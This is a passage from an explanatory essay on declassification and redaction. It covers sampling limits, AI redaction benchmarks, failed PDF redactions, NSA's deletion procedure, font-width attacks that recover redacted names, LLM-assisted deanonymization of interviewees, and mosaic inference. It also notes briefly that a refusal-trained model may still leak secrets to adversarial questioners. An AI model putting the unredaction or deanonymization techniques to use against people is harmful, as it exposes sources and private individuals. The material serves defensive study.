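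To remove nine records in May 2006, the Department of Energy had the Archives withdraw seven entire reels of microfilm and a glass slide. Each reel holds the equivalent of 2,100 pages, so readers lost access to nearly 15,000 pages. In a separate audit that year, ISOO found that agencies had also pulled records from the open shelves without good reason.

### What a clean sample proves

Because close reading is slow, an agency may prefer to read only a random sample closely and release the whole collection if it finds nothing. Finding nothing in the sample supports a weaker conclusion about the whole collection than most people expect.

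Suppose that a fraction *p* of the pages in a collection contains secrets. A page picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* pages picked at random are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

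With a clean sample of 100,000 pages, the limit is 3 in 100,000, which still allows 1,560 bad pages in a collection of 52 million. The audit of December 1999 found only about 40 classified pages in a collection of that size, so a sample of 100,000 would very likely have missed all of them. Lowering the limit to 40 pages would take a clean sample of 3.9 million. To be 95% sure that the collection contains no bad pages, the agency would have to read 95% of it, or 49 million pages, because a single bad page would then have a 5% chance of being in the unread part.

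The rule also assumes that the agency picks pages at random and recognizes every secret it sees. The department's checks on newly declassified files show what happens when the first assumption fails. By August 2003 the department had trained nearly 2,000 people from other agencies to recognize RD and FRD, and it believed that this had sharply reduced their errors. It compared 45 faulty documents in 813,000 newly declassified pages with 489 in the 1.28 million older pages it had audited that quarter, a sevenfold improvement. But without one bad Army series, the older files would have contained 151 faulty documents, and the improvement would have been only a little more than twofold.

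The Department of Energy's *Nineteenth Report* (November 2005) gave a better result, with no errors in 810,425 newly declassified pages. If those pages had been a random sample, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit at about 3.7 bad pages per million. But they came from nine collections, and errors cluster by collection, so nine is the fairer sample size. The exact formula for a sample that small gives an upper limit of 28%, so more than a quarter of all newly declassified collections could still have contained an error.

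The Department of Energy's *Thirteenth Report* (2003) found errors in five of 45 new collections, or 11%. If that rate had not improved by 2005, nine collections in a row would still have been free of errors about a third of the time. The training probably helped, but the clean result in 2005 is weak evidence that it did.

The second assumption, that reviewers recognize every secret in the sample, is harder to check. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles, to 3,120 bad pages in 52 million for the clean sample of 100,000 pages. Nobody outside the department knows what fraction its auditors recognized, because no check of their accuracy has been published.

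The same arithmetic applies to questioning a model. If testers ask a cleansed model 10,000 randomly chosen questions and it reveals no secrets, up to 3 in 10,000 questions of that kind could still draw one out. This limit holds only for questions chosen in the same way as the testers' questions, and someone who wants the secret will not ask at random.

### How well AI finds what should be cut

Software can review 4,000 pages without fatigue, and the 1998 law already directed the department to plan for automated tools. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well language models find sensitive passages in general. Neither uses classified documents, so they cannot give an error rate for nuclear secrets.

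Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) studied the redaction of personal information in *RedactionBench*. They assembled 200 documents, from tax forms to server logs, at the network security company A10 Networks and labelled every sensitive item by hand. Mandatory items, such as passwords, must always be redacted, while the sensitivity of contextual items depends on who is reading and why. The score is the number of mandatory items a reviewer redacts, divided by the total number of mandatory items plus penalties for needless or sloppy redactions.

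They also gave 85 American adults with university degrees short excerpts and plenty of time to review them. Even though the mandatory items were obvious secrets, these participants redacted only 89.4% of them. They left 94.1% of the harmless passages alone. They redacted 47.7% of the contextual items, but some people redacted nearly all of them and others hardly any.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 0.81 on the 48 documents that allow a comparison, and the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77. The best mean score on all 200 documents was 0.71. Newer models may do better, but the score is a poor guide for someone guarding secrets because it mixes two kinds of error. If a document has ten mandatory items, a reviewer who finds all ten and makes two small needless cuts scores 10/12, or 0.83. A reviewer who misses two items and cuts nothing else scores 0.80, despite having published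 two secrets. The human participants lost points mainly by cutting too much. They were also amateurs, so the models beat ordinary careful readers, not trained declassifiers.

In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured the two errors separately and came closer to the work of an intelligence agency. They took 514 real texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State, and wrote 187 policies on what to protect. They then broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, which are single facts that a reader could learn or infer. After one model redacted a text, another judged which facts a reader could still infer. They used these judgments to calculate the share of sensitive facts removed and the share of harmless facts kept.

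Eleven AI models, most of them from 2025, tried to remove sensitive facts from text in two ways. When they blacked out words, they removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. When they listed the violations and then rewrote the text in more general terms, they removed more. After two rounds of rewriting, GPT-5-mini, the most thorough model, had removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

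The researchers, who knew the policies well, also redacted the texts by hand. Their lightest version removed 62.8% of the sensitive facts and kept 85.2% of the harmless ones. After one round, GPT-5-mini had removed a similar share of the sensitive facts but kept only 57.2% of the harmless ones. Even the researchers' heaviest version removed only 72.6% of the sensitive facts, which suggests that secret and harmless facts in ordinary prose are often too closely connected to separate.

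These percentages depend heavily on which model is the judge. For the same set of blacked-out texts, the share of sensitive facts rated as removed was 36.4% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 86.6% with the more capable GPT-5. Jeon and colleagues think the larger models apply a stricter standard for what a reader can infer. The judges agreed on which methods were better, so the comparison between methods holds, but 80.9% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a given secret is safe.

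In another experiment by Jeon and colleagues, a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, removed 64.1% of the sensitive facts when given a whole text and 55.2% when given the text in pieces, because it processed earlier passages without the later ones that made them sensitive. A human reviewer who judges each page by itself has the same handicap. Jeon and colleagues warn against using fully automated redaction in high-stakes settings without close human supervision.

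A model could still save the supervisors a great deal of reading. Suppose 40 of 52 million pages contain secrets, and a model flags 95% of those and, by mistake, 1% of the clean pages. It would flag about 520,000 pages, 38 of them correctly. The department's 44 reviewers could read all the flagged pages in about five weeks at a page a minute each, a tenth of the pace of the 1999 audit. The two missed pages would be among the 51 million that nobody had read, and a random sample would be very unlikely to find them.

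## Text and metadata left inside redacted files

After identifying every secret in a document, a reviewer still has to remove them from the file. This is fairly simple on paper, because a good photocopy of a blacked-out page contains only what was visible on the page. A digital file can also contain text that isn't visible on any page. Officials and lawyers have repeatedly published files containing words they thought they had removed but had only covered.

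### How a PDF draws a page

Governments usually publish documents as PDFs. A scanned PDF stores each page as a grid of coloured dots, and blackening some of the dots destroys what they showed. A PDF made with a word processor usually consists of drawing commands, such as "print these words here" or "draw a rectangle there". Timothy Lee, then at Princeton University, explains the difference in *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (2011), his survey of American court filings, published by Freedom to Tinker.

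The program that displays a PDF carries out the commands in order, and each new shape covers whatever is already there. Suppose that someone opens the invented Port Ellery report and draws a black box over the words that identify the source. The commands for that line might look like this:

```
BT
/F1 12 Tf
72 700 Td
(A clerk in the harbour master's office told our officer) Tj
ET
0 0 0 rg
72 697 195 12 re
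f
```

`BT` and `ET` begin and end a piece of text. Between them, the file selects a font at size 12, moves to a point 72 units from the left edge of the page and 700 from the bottom, and prints the bracketed words. A unit is 1/72 of an inch. The last three lines choose black, outline a rectangle 195 units wide and 12 high, and fill it. On the screen, the reader sees a black bar followed by "told our officer", but the clerk's job is still in the fourth line of the file.

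To recover it, a reader drags the mouse across the bar, copies, and pastes into an empty document. The viewer collects the words from the text commands in that area and ignores the rectangle, which contains no text. A proper redaction changes the text command itself:

```
BT
/F1 12 Tf
270 700 Td
(told our officer) Tj
ET
0 0 0 rg
72 697 195 12 re
f
```

The two versions look the same on screen and on paper, so nobody can tell the safe one from the unsafe one by looking. (Even in the safe version, the width of the bar and the spacing of the letters may help someone guess the missing words.)

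Most programs compress the commands that draw a PDF page, so a text editor shows gibberish, but any PDF viewer reverses the compression. Some programs save an edit by adding the new version of a page to the end of the file and leaving the old one in place. Copying and pasting then won't reveal the removed text, but a tool that reads the whole file can recover the old page. If someone redacts a scanned page by laying a separate rectangle over the image, anyone can delete the rectangle and see the whole image.

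### Five failed redactions

On the weekend of 30 April 2005, the US-led military command in Iraq posted its report on a checkpoint shooting in which an American soldier had killed an Italian intelligence officer. Black boxes covered the classified sections. According to Stars and Stripes (2005), bloggers quickly found that they could recover the covered text, and the command took the report down the same weekend. Colonel C. Donald Alston, the command's communications chief, called the procedures "inadequate", but officials could not say exactly how the mistake had happened.

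The Register's *That classified US military report's secrets in full* (2005) reported that copies of the file, and of a version with the hidden text restored, were already widely available. The Register also went through the hidden passages and accused the military of withholding some of them only to avoid embarrassment. A failed redaction invites this kind of accusation because readers can see exactly what the reviewer chose to hide.

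A year later, the telephone company AT&T was fighting a lawsuit that accused it of helping a government wiretapping programme. Its lawyers filed a 25-page brief with thick black lines over text on three pages. *AT&T leaks sensitive info in NSA suit* (McCullagh, 2006) reported that some PDF programs, including Apple's Preview, let readers copy the text under the lines. The hidden text was not classified and revealed nothing about how any surveillance worked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil liberties group that brought the case, had redacted its own filings correctly by saving the pages as images.

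The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Breach of Sensitive Security Information* (2010) is the best account of how such a mistake gets through an organization. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening passengers at US airports, wanted to let companies bidding for screening work read its screening manual. The manual contained "sensitive security information", a legal category for unclassified material that is closed to the public. In June 2008 the office running the contracts asked TSA's specialists in such information for a redacted version within four working days.

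The specialists did not finish the redactions until 7 July. They normally put a document through three successive reviews, but this time three or four of them met at 1 p.m. with printed copies and agreed on the cuts. One of them then made the files and emailed them at 3:03 p.m. The specialists' written instructions called for two redacted files that looked identical and had the same kind of name, although only one was secure. Staff also missed a software setting, unnamed in the Inspector General's public report, that would have made the hidden text inaccessible. The office's only quality check was to search the finished file for text, which should have exposed the error.

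The office had two more chances to notice the hidden text. In August 2008 a colleague returned the file because the header and footer still labelled it as sensitive. TSA posted it on a government procurement website on 3 March 2009, and a week later staff pointed out the label again. A senior member of the specialist office replied that no harm had been done and that TSA should publish a corrected version. The office then properly removed the header and footer, the only fault visible on the page, but left the rest of the text under its black boxes.

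TSA posted the new version on 16 March. Neither the contracts office nor the purchasing office had tested the file, since both thought this was the specialists' job. The manual stayed in the website's archive after TSA awarded the contract in August. On 5 December a TSA employee warned several offices. The agency's leaders heard the next evening and had the file removed. They then ordered staff to treat every screening manual as sensitive and to check whether airport security needed to change.

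Janet Napolitano, the Homeland Security secretary, told senators that a contract employee had made the error and TSA supervisors were also involved. She said that travellers had never been at risk, repeating TSA's statements that the manual was out of date and had never gone into use, according to *DHS takes action in bungled posting of airport security secrets*. But just before publication, TSA had compared the redacted version with the current manual and judged the differences insignificant, so the manual was close to current when it appeared, even if it was out of date by December.

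In February 2011, the UK Parliament's website published a Ministry of Defence paper on reactors for future nuclear submarines, with some passages blacked out. In April, the press noticed that readers could copy the hidden text. RNZ's *Secret technical data on subs published online* (2011) reported that the ministry had admitted the mistake and published a secure version. The Register's *Redaction FAIL* (2011) pointed out that Google had automatically made a readable text copy when the file went up, so nobody had even needed to copy and paste. It added that the ministry had originally classified the paper as Restricted, one level above unclassified, so news reports of "secret" information exaggerated its sensitivity.

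After the ministry's admission, *The Daily Telegraph* examined a small sample of other documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. It found four similar failures in three departments, according to *Secrets revealed after newspaper uncovers technical errors in MoD data*. Channel 4 News described an older version of the same fault in a Department of Health document, where people could read names under the marker pen by holding the paper up to the light. The National Archives' guidelines had warned about marker pen since 2006 and told staff to photocopy the page a second time.

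On 8 January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, filed a response to the special counsel's claim that he had lied after agreeing to cooperate. Black bars covered parts of the filing, but CJR's *Thank you to everyone who can't redact documents properly* (2019) describes how *Guardian* reporter Jon Swaine read the covered text by copying it into a new document. The judge quickly ordered the filing taken down and the lawyers submitted a properly redacted version, but The Bulwark's *Manafort's Lawyers Make Epic Clerical Error* concluded that "the damage was done". The Associated Press had already read and reported on the hidden passages, in a story carried by WGBH (2019).

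Most of the information in these files was modestly sensitive. Only the redactions in the Baghdad report and the submarine paper covered classified information. All five cases became known because someone tried copying the text and then publicized what they found. A foreign intelligence service that did the same would have kept quiet. The TSA manual was online for nine months before anyone reported the problem, and nobody knows who else had read it by then.

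### Names in an edit history

Even when nobody has tried to hide anything in a file, it can leak information through its metadata, which is information about the file itself, such as authors, dates and earlier edits. In early 2003 the British prime minister's office published a dossier on Iraq's security and intelligence organizations as a Microsoft Word file. Glen Rangwala, a politics lecturer at Cambridge, soon showed that much of it came from published articles and a student's thesis, which raised the question of who had compiled it.

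In *Microsoft Word bytes Tony Blair in the butt* (2003), Richard Smith, a security consultant in Boston, describes how he examined the dossier's Word file. Word files at that time usually contained a log of the last ten edits, with the name of each user and the location of each saved copy. Word could not display the log, so Smith wrote a small program to extract it. The log contained four people's names and showed that someone had copied the dossier to a floppy disk. Rangwala passed the names to reporters, and one reporter identified the officials.

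All four worked for a Downing Street unit the government had set up to make its case for the war, according to Waugh's *The rush to war* (2003). In June, members of Parliament asked the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, about the names, and he could not explain why they were in the published file. An official who had read the whole dossier in Word before publication would have seen nothing wrong.

The government published its next Iraq report only as a PDF. A PDF does not contain a revision log, but the software that converts a Word file to a PDF can copy across the author's name and other document details. Smith, who thought the switch to PDF solved the problem, was therefore only partly right that PDFs "do not contain revision logs or hidden author information".

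### How often the boxes fail

Lee's 2011 survey is the best evidence of how often black-box redactions fail, which news stories do not show. He used 1.8 million documents that volunteers in the RECAP project had gathered from PACER, the online system for US federal court records. His program looked for rectangles with the colour, shape and drawing commands typical of redactions, and found them in about 2,000 documents. It flagged a few hundred files that appeared to have text beneath a rectangle, which Lee checked by hand, confirming 194 failures.

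About 130 of the 194 came from commercial lawsuits, in which companies had tried to hide sales figures or product details. Others exposed medical information, home addresses, or the names of witnesses and jurors.

The failures amount to about one in 9,300 of all the documents, but almost one in ten of those with black boxes. The second figure is the relevant one for someone about to publish a redacted file. The choice of method mattered more than anything else Lee measured. Another 3,500 or so documents had Xs in place of the sensitive words, a method that cannot fail in this way because the words are gone. With those included, the failure rate for redacted documents was about 3.5%.

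Lee's collection probably contained more than 194 failures, because his program could not detect removable boxes over scanned pages, which usually have no text commands. He also warned that the collection was not a random sample of PACER's roughly 500 million documents. The same rate across all of PACER would imply about 54,000 failures, but he said only that there were thousands and "probably tens of thousands".

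In a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (2011), Lee sorted 6,208 redacted documents from the same collection by what they hid. Most contained Social Security numbers, which software could find and remove. About 1,000 contained confidential information that would be risky to expose. If their redactions failed as often as the rest, between 35 and 100 of these documents would have leaked that information. These figures are for redactions by lawyers, and no comparable survey covers staff who release classified documents.

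### The National Security Agency's procedure

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects US signals intelligence and helps protect government communications, issued instructions in December 2005, seven months after the Baghdad failure. Route Fifty's *In wake of TSA breach, a refresher on redacting PDFs* (2009) linked the two, along with similar slips at the White House, the Justice Department and the United Nations. The central idea of NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) is "Deletion not Redaction". Readers can almost always recover what someone has merely covered, so the secret has to leave the Word document before the PDF exists. Each step closes off a different way for information to survive:

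| Step | What it defends against |
|---|---|
| Save a copy of the Word file under a new, harmless name and edit only the copy | Damage to the original, and a file name that gives something away |
| Turn off Track Changes | Word keeping the deleted words as a recorded edit |
| Delete the secret text, pictures and all comments, and fill the gaps with Xs or grey rectangles | Words that survive under a box, in an invisible colour or in a shrunken picture |
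| Reread the copy, including headers, footers, captions and notes | Secrets repeated outside the main text |
| Copy what is left into a new, blank document | Leftover traces of how the old document was written |
| Turn off the PDF settings that carry over document details, comments or the source file | Author names, reviewers' remarks, or the whole original travelling inside the PDF |
| Convert to PDF | Word's version history, and data behind the visible part of a spreadsheet |
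| Review the PDF | Missed passages and damaged layout |

The filler preserves the report's layout. Without it, deleting a paragraph pulls up everything below and moves tables and page breaks, so an official will be tempted to undo the deletion and draw a box over the text instead. NSA also explains that converting to PDF doesn't make a box drawn in Word safe, because the converter copies both the box and the text under it. In the software NSA tested, the setting that carries over document details was on by default, so an author's name could reach a PDF without anyone choosing to include it.

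Copying the remaining text into a blank document works much like typing a tearline into an empty file. The new file should contain only what the editor put there, apart from a few details from Word's default template, so NSA's procedure can end with a simple visual review. But if the editor covered the sensitive text with a box instead of deleting it, the page will still look right, and a visual review won't reveal the mistake.

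Lee's tests assume that the redaction may have failed. The simplest is to copy the redacted area and paste it elsewhere, which catches most failures. A stricter test is to delete the rectangles from the file and see what is underneath. After the TSA case, the Inspector General recommended that someone other than the person who made the redactions search each file for words known to have been redacted. The releaser can do this more easily than an outsider, who does not know which words to look for. The search would still miss words inside a picture.

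NSA wrote its 2005 guide for documents that start in Word, and updated the steps for Word 2007 in *Redacting with Confidence* (2008). A later guide, *Redaction of PDF Files Using Adobe Acrobat Professional X*, explains how to use Adobe's redaction tool on documents that exist only as PDFs. Lee had found that the tool worked correctly when he and his colleagues used it.

### Checking the page instead of the file

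All these failures happened because the people who checked the documents looked at the page, as a reader would, and the secret was somewhere else in the file. TSA's staff handled the manual several times after the error and each time judged it by its appearance. Downing Street's staff could not have found the edit history by looking at the page, since Word did not show it.

An AI model trained to refuse questions about a secret resembles a PDF page with a box drawn over the text. A tester who reads the model's answers is checking only how the page looks, and cannot search the model for the words that should be gone, as the releaser of a PDF can search the file.

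People still make this mistake even with documents, where testing for it takes a few seconds. In December 2025, twenty years after NSA's guide, the Justice Department released some PDFs from the Epstein files with text still in the file under black bars, according to Daring Fireball's *Trump Justice Department Dopes Made the Rookiest of Rookie Mistakes* (2025). The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that collects court records, has run its *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector* on millions of PDFs and reports that people "routinely fail" to redact properly. That is not a rate that can be compared with Lee's, so it is unclear whether the error has become rarer.

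The mistake persists partly because the person who makes it sees no sign of it. The bar appears where it should, the file opens normally, and the error comes to light only if a stranger copies the text and tells someone. Many of the people who redact files are also not specialists, and few people look up instructions for something as simple as drawing a black rectangle. AT&T's lawyers filed their brief four months after NSA had published its guide, and the British ministry released its paper five years after the National Archives had published guidelines.

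PDF software makes it easy to redact a file the wrong way. Above the Law, a legal news site, blamed the Manafort error on the default way of redacting a PDF, which only adds a black layer over the text. The most foolproof alternative is to turn every page into an image, but readers then can't search or copy the text that is meant to be public, which is why Lee advised against printing, marking and rescanning. Images also shut out blind readers whose software reads text aloud. The Inspector General noted that TSA's properly locked files seemed to break federal accessibility rules for this reason. An office that wants to publish a searchable document therefore has to leave live text in the file and make sure that none of the redacted text remains.

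Organizations also tend to leave the check to someone else. At TSA, the offices that published the manual relied on the specialists, who did not run their own test. Recipients are more careful, and according to Above the Law, the first thing a trained trial lawyer does with a redacted filing is copy the blacked-out part into another document.

In 2011 Lee wrote to the judge who chaired the federal courts' committee on rules of procedure and proposed that the courts run that check automatically on every new filing before it went online. He released his program into the public domain so that the courts could adapt it. In 2019 the Manafort filing reached the public with the redacted text still under the bars.

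## What readers can work out from the text that remains

When a releaser deletes the secret words from a file, as NSA advises, readers can't recover them by copying text out of the file. They can still try to work out what is missing by measuring the gap, studying the sentence around it, looking for another copy that a different reviewer redacted, or combining the page with facts from elsewhere.

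### One missing word in a briefing memo

In April 2004 the US government released a redacted CIA briefing memo, written for President George W. Bush, to the commission investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001. David Naccache, a cryptographer at the smart-card maker Gemplus, saw it on television over Easter. He asked Claire Whelan, a graduate student he was supervising at Dublin City University, to find one blacked-out word. *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo* (Butler, 2004) reported that she found it in less than a week.

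Letters vary in width in most typefaces. In Times New Roman an "m" is nearly three times as wide as an "l", so most dictionary words will not fit a bar exactly as long as the word beneath it. Whelan's software straightened the scanned page, identified the font and measured the bar, and 1,530 dictionary words fitted to within three pixels. A grammar program reduced these to 346 that made sense in the sentence. Someone then read the list and kept seven, from which the researchers picked the one they found most plausible in the circumstances.

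The software did most of the sorting, but people made the final choice, and neither Butler nor *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words* (Markoff, 2004) reported official confirmation that they were right. Naccache said the method fails on more than two or three consecutive words and cannot recover a blacked-out paragraph. One intelligence expert told Butler that rumours about likely words might do as much damage as the full text. That worry is reasonable when the missing word is a name, because smugglers who guess the wrong clerk may harm someone who never spoke to an intelligence officer.

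How much the length of a redaction bar reveals depends on the typeface. In Courier, every letter has the same width, so the length reveals only the number of letters. In January 2004 the State Department told its staff to switch from Courier to Times New Roman, whose letters vary in width.

### Counting a leak in bits

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves a list of equally likely candidates. Finding one candidate among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, the number of halvings that leaves only one.

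Suppose that the Port Ellery report had named the clerk, that a reviewer deleted the name properly, and that the smugglers have a list of the port's 1,000 employees. They need log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to identify the clerk. If only 4 names on the list fit the gap, they need just log₂ 4 = 2 more bits, so the gap has leaked

log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 4 = log₂ (1,000 / 4) ≈ 8 bits

The smugglers could get the remaining information from the answers to two questions, for example who was at work on 4 May and who had access to the harbour master's office. If they had started with a list of a million names, the same 8 bits would have left them with about 4,000 suspects. The danger therefore depends on how many names the reader starts with, which the releaser usually doesn't know.

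### Letters slightly out of place

Whelan measured a scanned image, but a PDF with live text records the position of each letter far more finely, in units of 1/6,000 of an inch at 12-point size. Most redaction tools replace the chosen words with a blank of exactly the same width, so the rest of the line doesn't move. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2023) showed how much this precision reveals about the deleted words, and identified a second, previously undescribed leak.

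The second leak comes from Microsoft Word, which uses slightly different letter widths when it lays out a page on the screen and when it saves the page as a PDF. Word adds up the differences along each line and occasionally shifts a letter to correct for them. The shifts are too small to see, but each one depends on the letters to its left. If a redaction tool deletes a name, the letters after the gap keep their shifts, which the name helped determine. A candidate name must then match the pattern of shifts as well as the width of the gap.

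The University of Illinois researchers simulated redactions of surnames in newspaper text, with common surnames appearing more often, as they do on voter rolls. Identifying a surname from that mix takes 13.1 bits of information on average. The table shows how many bits a 10-point redaction leaked, and how often guessing the most common surname that fitted would have been right.

| Font | Bits leaked by width alone | Right guesses | Bits leaked by width and Word's nudges | Right guesses |
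|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | 7.8 | 28% | 10.8 | 59% |
| Arial | 7.9 | 28% | 10.7 | 58% |
| Calibri | 11.4 | 66% | 12.2 | 81% |

The figures with nudges are for Word versions from 2007 to 2016. Calibri, which became the default Office font in 2007, leaks the most information because its letters vary most in width. A surname in Courier leaked only 2.7 bits.

### How many real redactions gave way

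Real documents proved much harder. Bland and colleagues searched about 23,000 US government documents from Freedom of Information Act releases, inspector general reports, and a scholarly archive of national security records. They found no text left under black bars, so the agencies had avoided the mistake in the Manafort filing. They then selected 778 redactions where the hidden text seemed to be a name or a nationality and the spacing matched Microsoft Word's pattern exactly.

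Only 8 of the 778 redactions, about 1%, could be narrowed to a single candidate. Five of those were among the nine redactions in the scholarly archive, where the missing words were nationalities and the list of possibilities had 509 entries. The other three were among the 769 personal names, which the researchers compared with a list of about seven million. In the freedom-of-information releases, the median redaction was narrowed to 494 names. That is about 14,000 times fewer than the full list, a reduction of nearly 14 bits, which in principle is more than enough to identify one of the port's 1,000 employees.

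More than half of the searches for personal names returned nothing, usually because the name was missing from the list or appeared in a form the list didn't cover. An earlier version of *Story Beyond the Eye* by Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) described the other 348 as broken redactions, but that figure counts every search that returned at least one candidate.

Some of those 348 lists probably don't contain the right name. In court filings where the names were still readable under the bars, only 28% had a form that the researchers' list covered. If the same was true of the agencies' documents, about 28% of the searches should have returned candidates, but 45% did. More than a third of the lists would then contain only wrong names. Bland and colleagues therefore warn that the method can rule names out but can't establish what a bar hides.

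The gap between 81% in the simulation and 1% in real documents is smaller than it looks. The simulation counted lucky guesses as successes and assumed that the name was on the list, while the 1% figure counts only cases where a single candidate remained. The researchers also tested only the first redaction on each line, in documents that matched one program's spacing. Someone with a short list of candidates and some knowledge of the case would do better than 1%.

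### What the redaction tools leave behind

Bland and colleagues also tested 11 redaction tools that an ordinary user might find with a web search. Two left the full text in the file, which their makers have since fixed. Four deleted the text but preserved both its exact width and the nudges, and two preserved only the width. The other three, including Adobe Acrobat at its usual settings, turned the page into an image that still showed the approximate width. Adobe disputes that its tool works this way. Lee, who judged that Adobe's tool worked correctly, was checking whether it removed the words, which it does.

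The safest fix, given in NSA's guide, is to replace the name in the original Word file before making the PDF, so that Word calculates its spacing from the replacement. The replacement should always be the same length, such as the word REDACTED, because a row of Xs as long as the name would reveal roughly how long the name was.

Often the agency has no Word file or cannot legally change the text. In those cases, Bland and colleagues advise hiding the whole line, or at least enough neighbouring words to make guessing impractical. Their free software can also round the gap to a standard width, remove the nudges and convert the page to a font whose letters are all the same width. Turning the page into an image removes only part of the leak. In a test with ten names in 12-point Times New Roman, the width leaked about 11 bits in the original file and about 8 in an image at 300 dots per inch. The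 shading of the dots at the edges of letters may leak more.

All these fixes alter the visible page, which courts and historians would rather keep unchanged. Microsoft and Adobe acknowledged that the attacks are possible, but by 2023 neither was known to have made software changes that would help much.

### Guessing from context

After the measuring in 2004, grammar and plausibility cut 1,530 candidate words to seven, and a language model is well suited to those steps. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) argues that foreign intelligence services will use models this way on American releases. Klein once chaired the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews intelligence programmes. He points out that a rival could fine-tune a model on stolen files, the documents Edward Snowden took, and everything the United States has officially declassified.

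Klein expects a model to have two advantages over human analysts. It might notice habits that people miss, such as an adjective that officials tend to use only when they write about one kind of technology. It could also go through far more documents than the few analysts who know the subject. Klein accepts that most of its guesses might be wrong, but thinks a few good ones would justify the effort, because analysts can discard the rest.

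Klein reports no test of this, and the idea predates today's models. By 2013 the historian Matthew Connelly was leading the Declassification Engine, a project in which software learned statistical links between the text and the redactions in declassified records, according to Nautilus' *A Computer Program That Hacks Language Exposes US Secrets*. New Statesman (2013) noted that agencies had redacted to different standards at different times, which gives another clue to what a redaction covers. In a comment under Schneier's *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024), Bland wrote that his group had tried a language model and that it worked mainly as an easier way to automate web searches for likely names.

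Automated searching can sometimes identify the people behind redacted text. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, chose the 24 that mentioned published work and had a model with web access look for the publications. The model found the right one for six of them, taking about four minutes and costing less than 50 cents per interview. Some were theses, which have a single author, so finding them identified the interviewee. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts and that the redaction was only a courtesy.

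In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on 33 of the interviews. Their system named 11 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, although they had no answer key. They could check the system's answers for 338 users of the forum Hacker News, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed names and links, the system correctly identified 226 users, misidentified 25, and declined to answer in nearly all the other cases. These users were not trying to hide their identities, so the rate would be lower for anyone careful.

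In these experiments, the visible description of a research project or a career was enough to find a match despite the gaps, just as "declared as farm machinery" was enough to narrow the search for the Port Ellery source to three people. The searches succeeded because the matching papers and profiles were public. The records that could identify an intelligence source, such as a visitors' book or a staff rota, are mostly private, so a member of the public would usually fail, but the service that keeps those records might succeed.

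In the redaction benchmark by Jeon and colleagues, the judging model could still infer roughly half or more of the sensitive facts from text with words blacked out. When the researchers removed the evidence for a fact, the model wrongly labeled that fact inferable in only 2.6% of cases, so it was not simply guessing.

Klein recommends that agencies use language models to attack their own releases before publishing them. For new reports, he also suggests the Canadian practice of replacing each secret passage with a phrase in square brackets, such as "[*specific activity*]". The phrase's length doesn't depend on the length of the original, and the sentence stays readable. To keep readers' trust, Klein proposes that the court or committee that wrote the report also write the phrases, and that the intelligence agency check only that they are unclassified. Bracketed phrases can't help with historical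 documents.

### The same document released twice

*Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) reproduces a 1987 White House message that the government released twice, with different parts hidden. One version shows a passage about a foreign country's debts and hides a question about ships, while the other shows the question and hides the country. Each version is puzzling on its own, but a reader who has both, along with an old newspaper report, can see how the debts and the ships were connected, and probably why each reviewer was worried.

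Both reviewers may have been careful, each hiding enough to protect the secret in their own version. The remedy, which Rollings and Oard call straightforward, is to show every reviewer the earlier decisions about the same document. Software that redacts consistently would help too. According to Klein, the State Department has trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and used them on more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. But more consistent redactions would also give an outsider's model a clearer pattern to learn.

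A partly redacted version is even more useful to a reader who later obtains the full text, because comparing the two shows what kind of thing that agency hides. Klein quotes an AI expert who said that such pairs would be "gold" for training a model to guess at other redactions. A rival could build these pairs by matching stolen originals with official releases. Someone with versions of an AI model from before and after its secrets were removed could make a similar comparison.

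### Harmless facts that add up

A reader can also work out a secret by combining documents that have nothing redacted. Suppose one office reports that four warehouses hold 500 crates in total, and over the years other offices mention that three of them hold 120, 150 and 90. The reader can then calculate that the fourth holds 140, even if that number is the only secret and appears in no document. Officials call this the mosaic problem. The Department of Energy warned in 1999 that scraps of released weapons information can help the "mosaic and compilation techniques" of intelligence services.

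A reviewer who wants to keep readers from working out a secret by combining a release with public information has to consider everything already public, which is more than anyone can read. Rollings and Oard tested whether software could do it. They took 4,000 questions from a collection designed so that answering required facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. They treated each answer as a secret, nine passages as already public, and a tenth passage as the one being considered for release.

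The best program, Beam Retriever, found 2,722 of the secrets when it had all ten passages. The researchers then deleted each sentence of the new tenth passage in turn, and for 2,083 of those secrets, no single deletion stopped the program from finding the answer. Sometimes the public passages alone were enough, and sometimes two sentences gave the same clue. Deleting one sentence could therefore protect only 639 secrets, less than a quarter of those the program had found.

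GPT-4o was also poor at choosing which sentence to remove. It picked a protective one in 54% of the cases where one existed, which was no better than chance. Even the cuts that stopped GPT-4o from finding an answer gave less than half the achievable protection against another model, Beam Retriever. A releaser who tests a document against one model can't assume it is safe from another.

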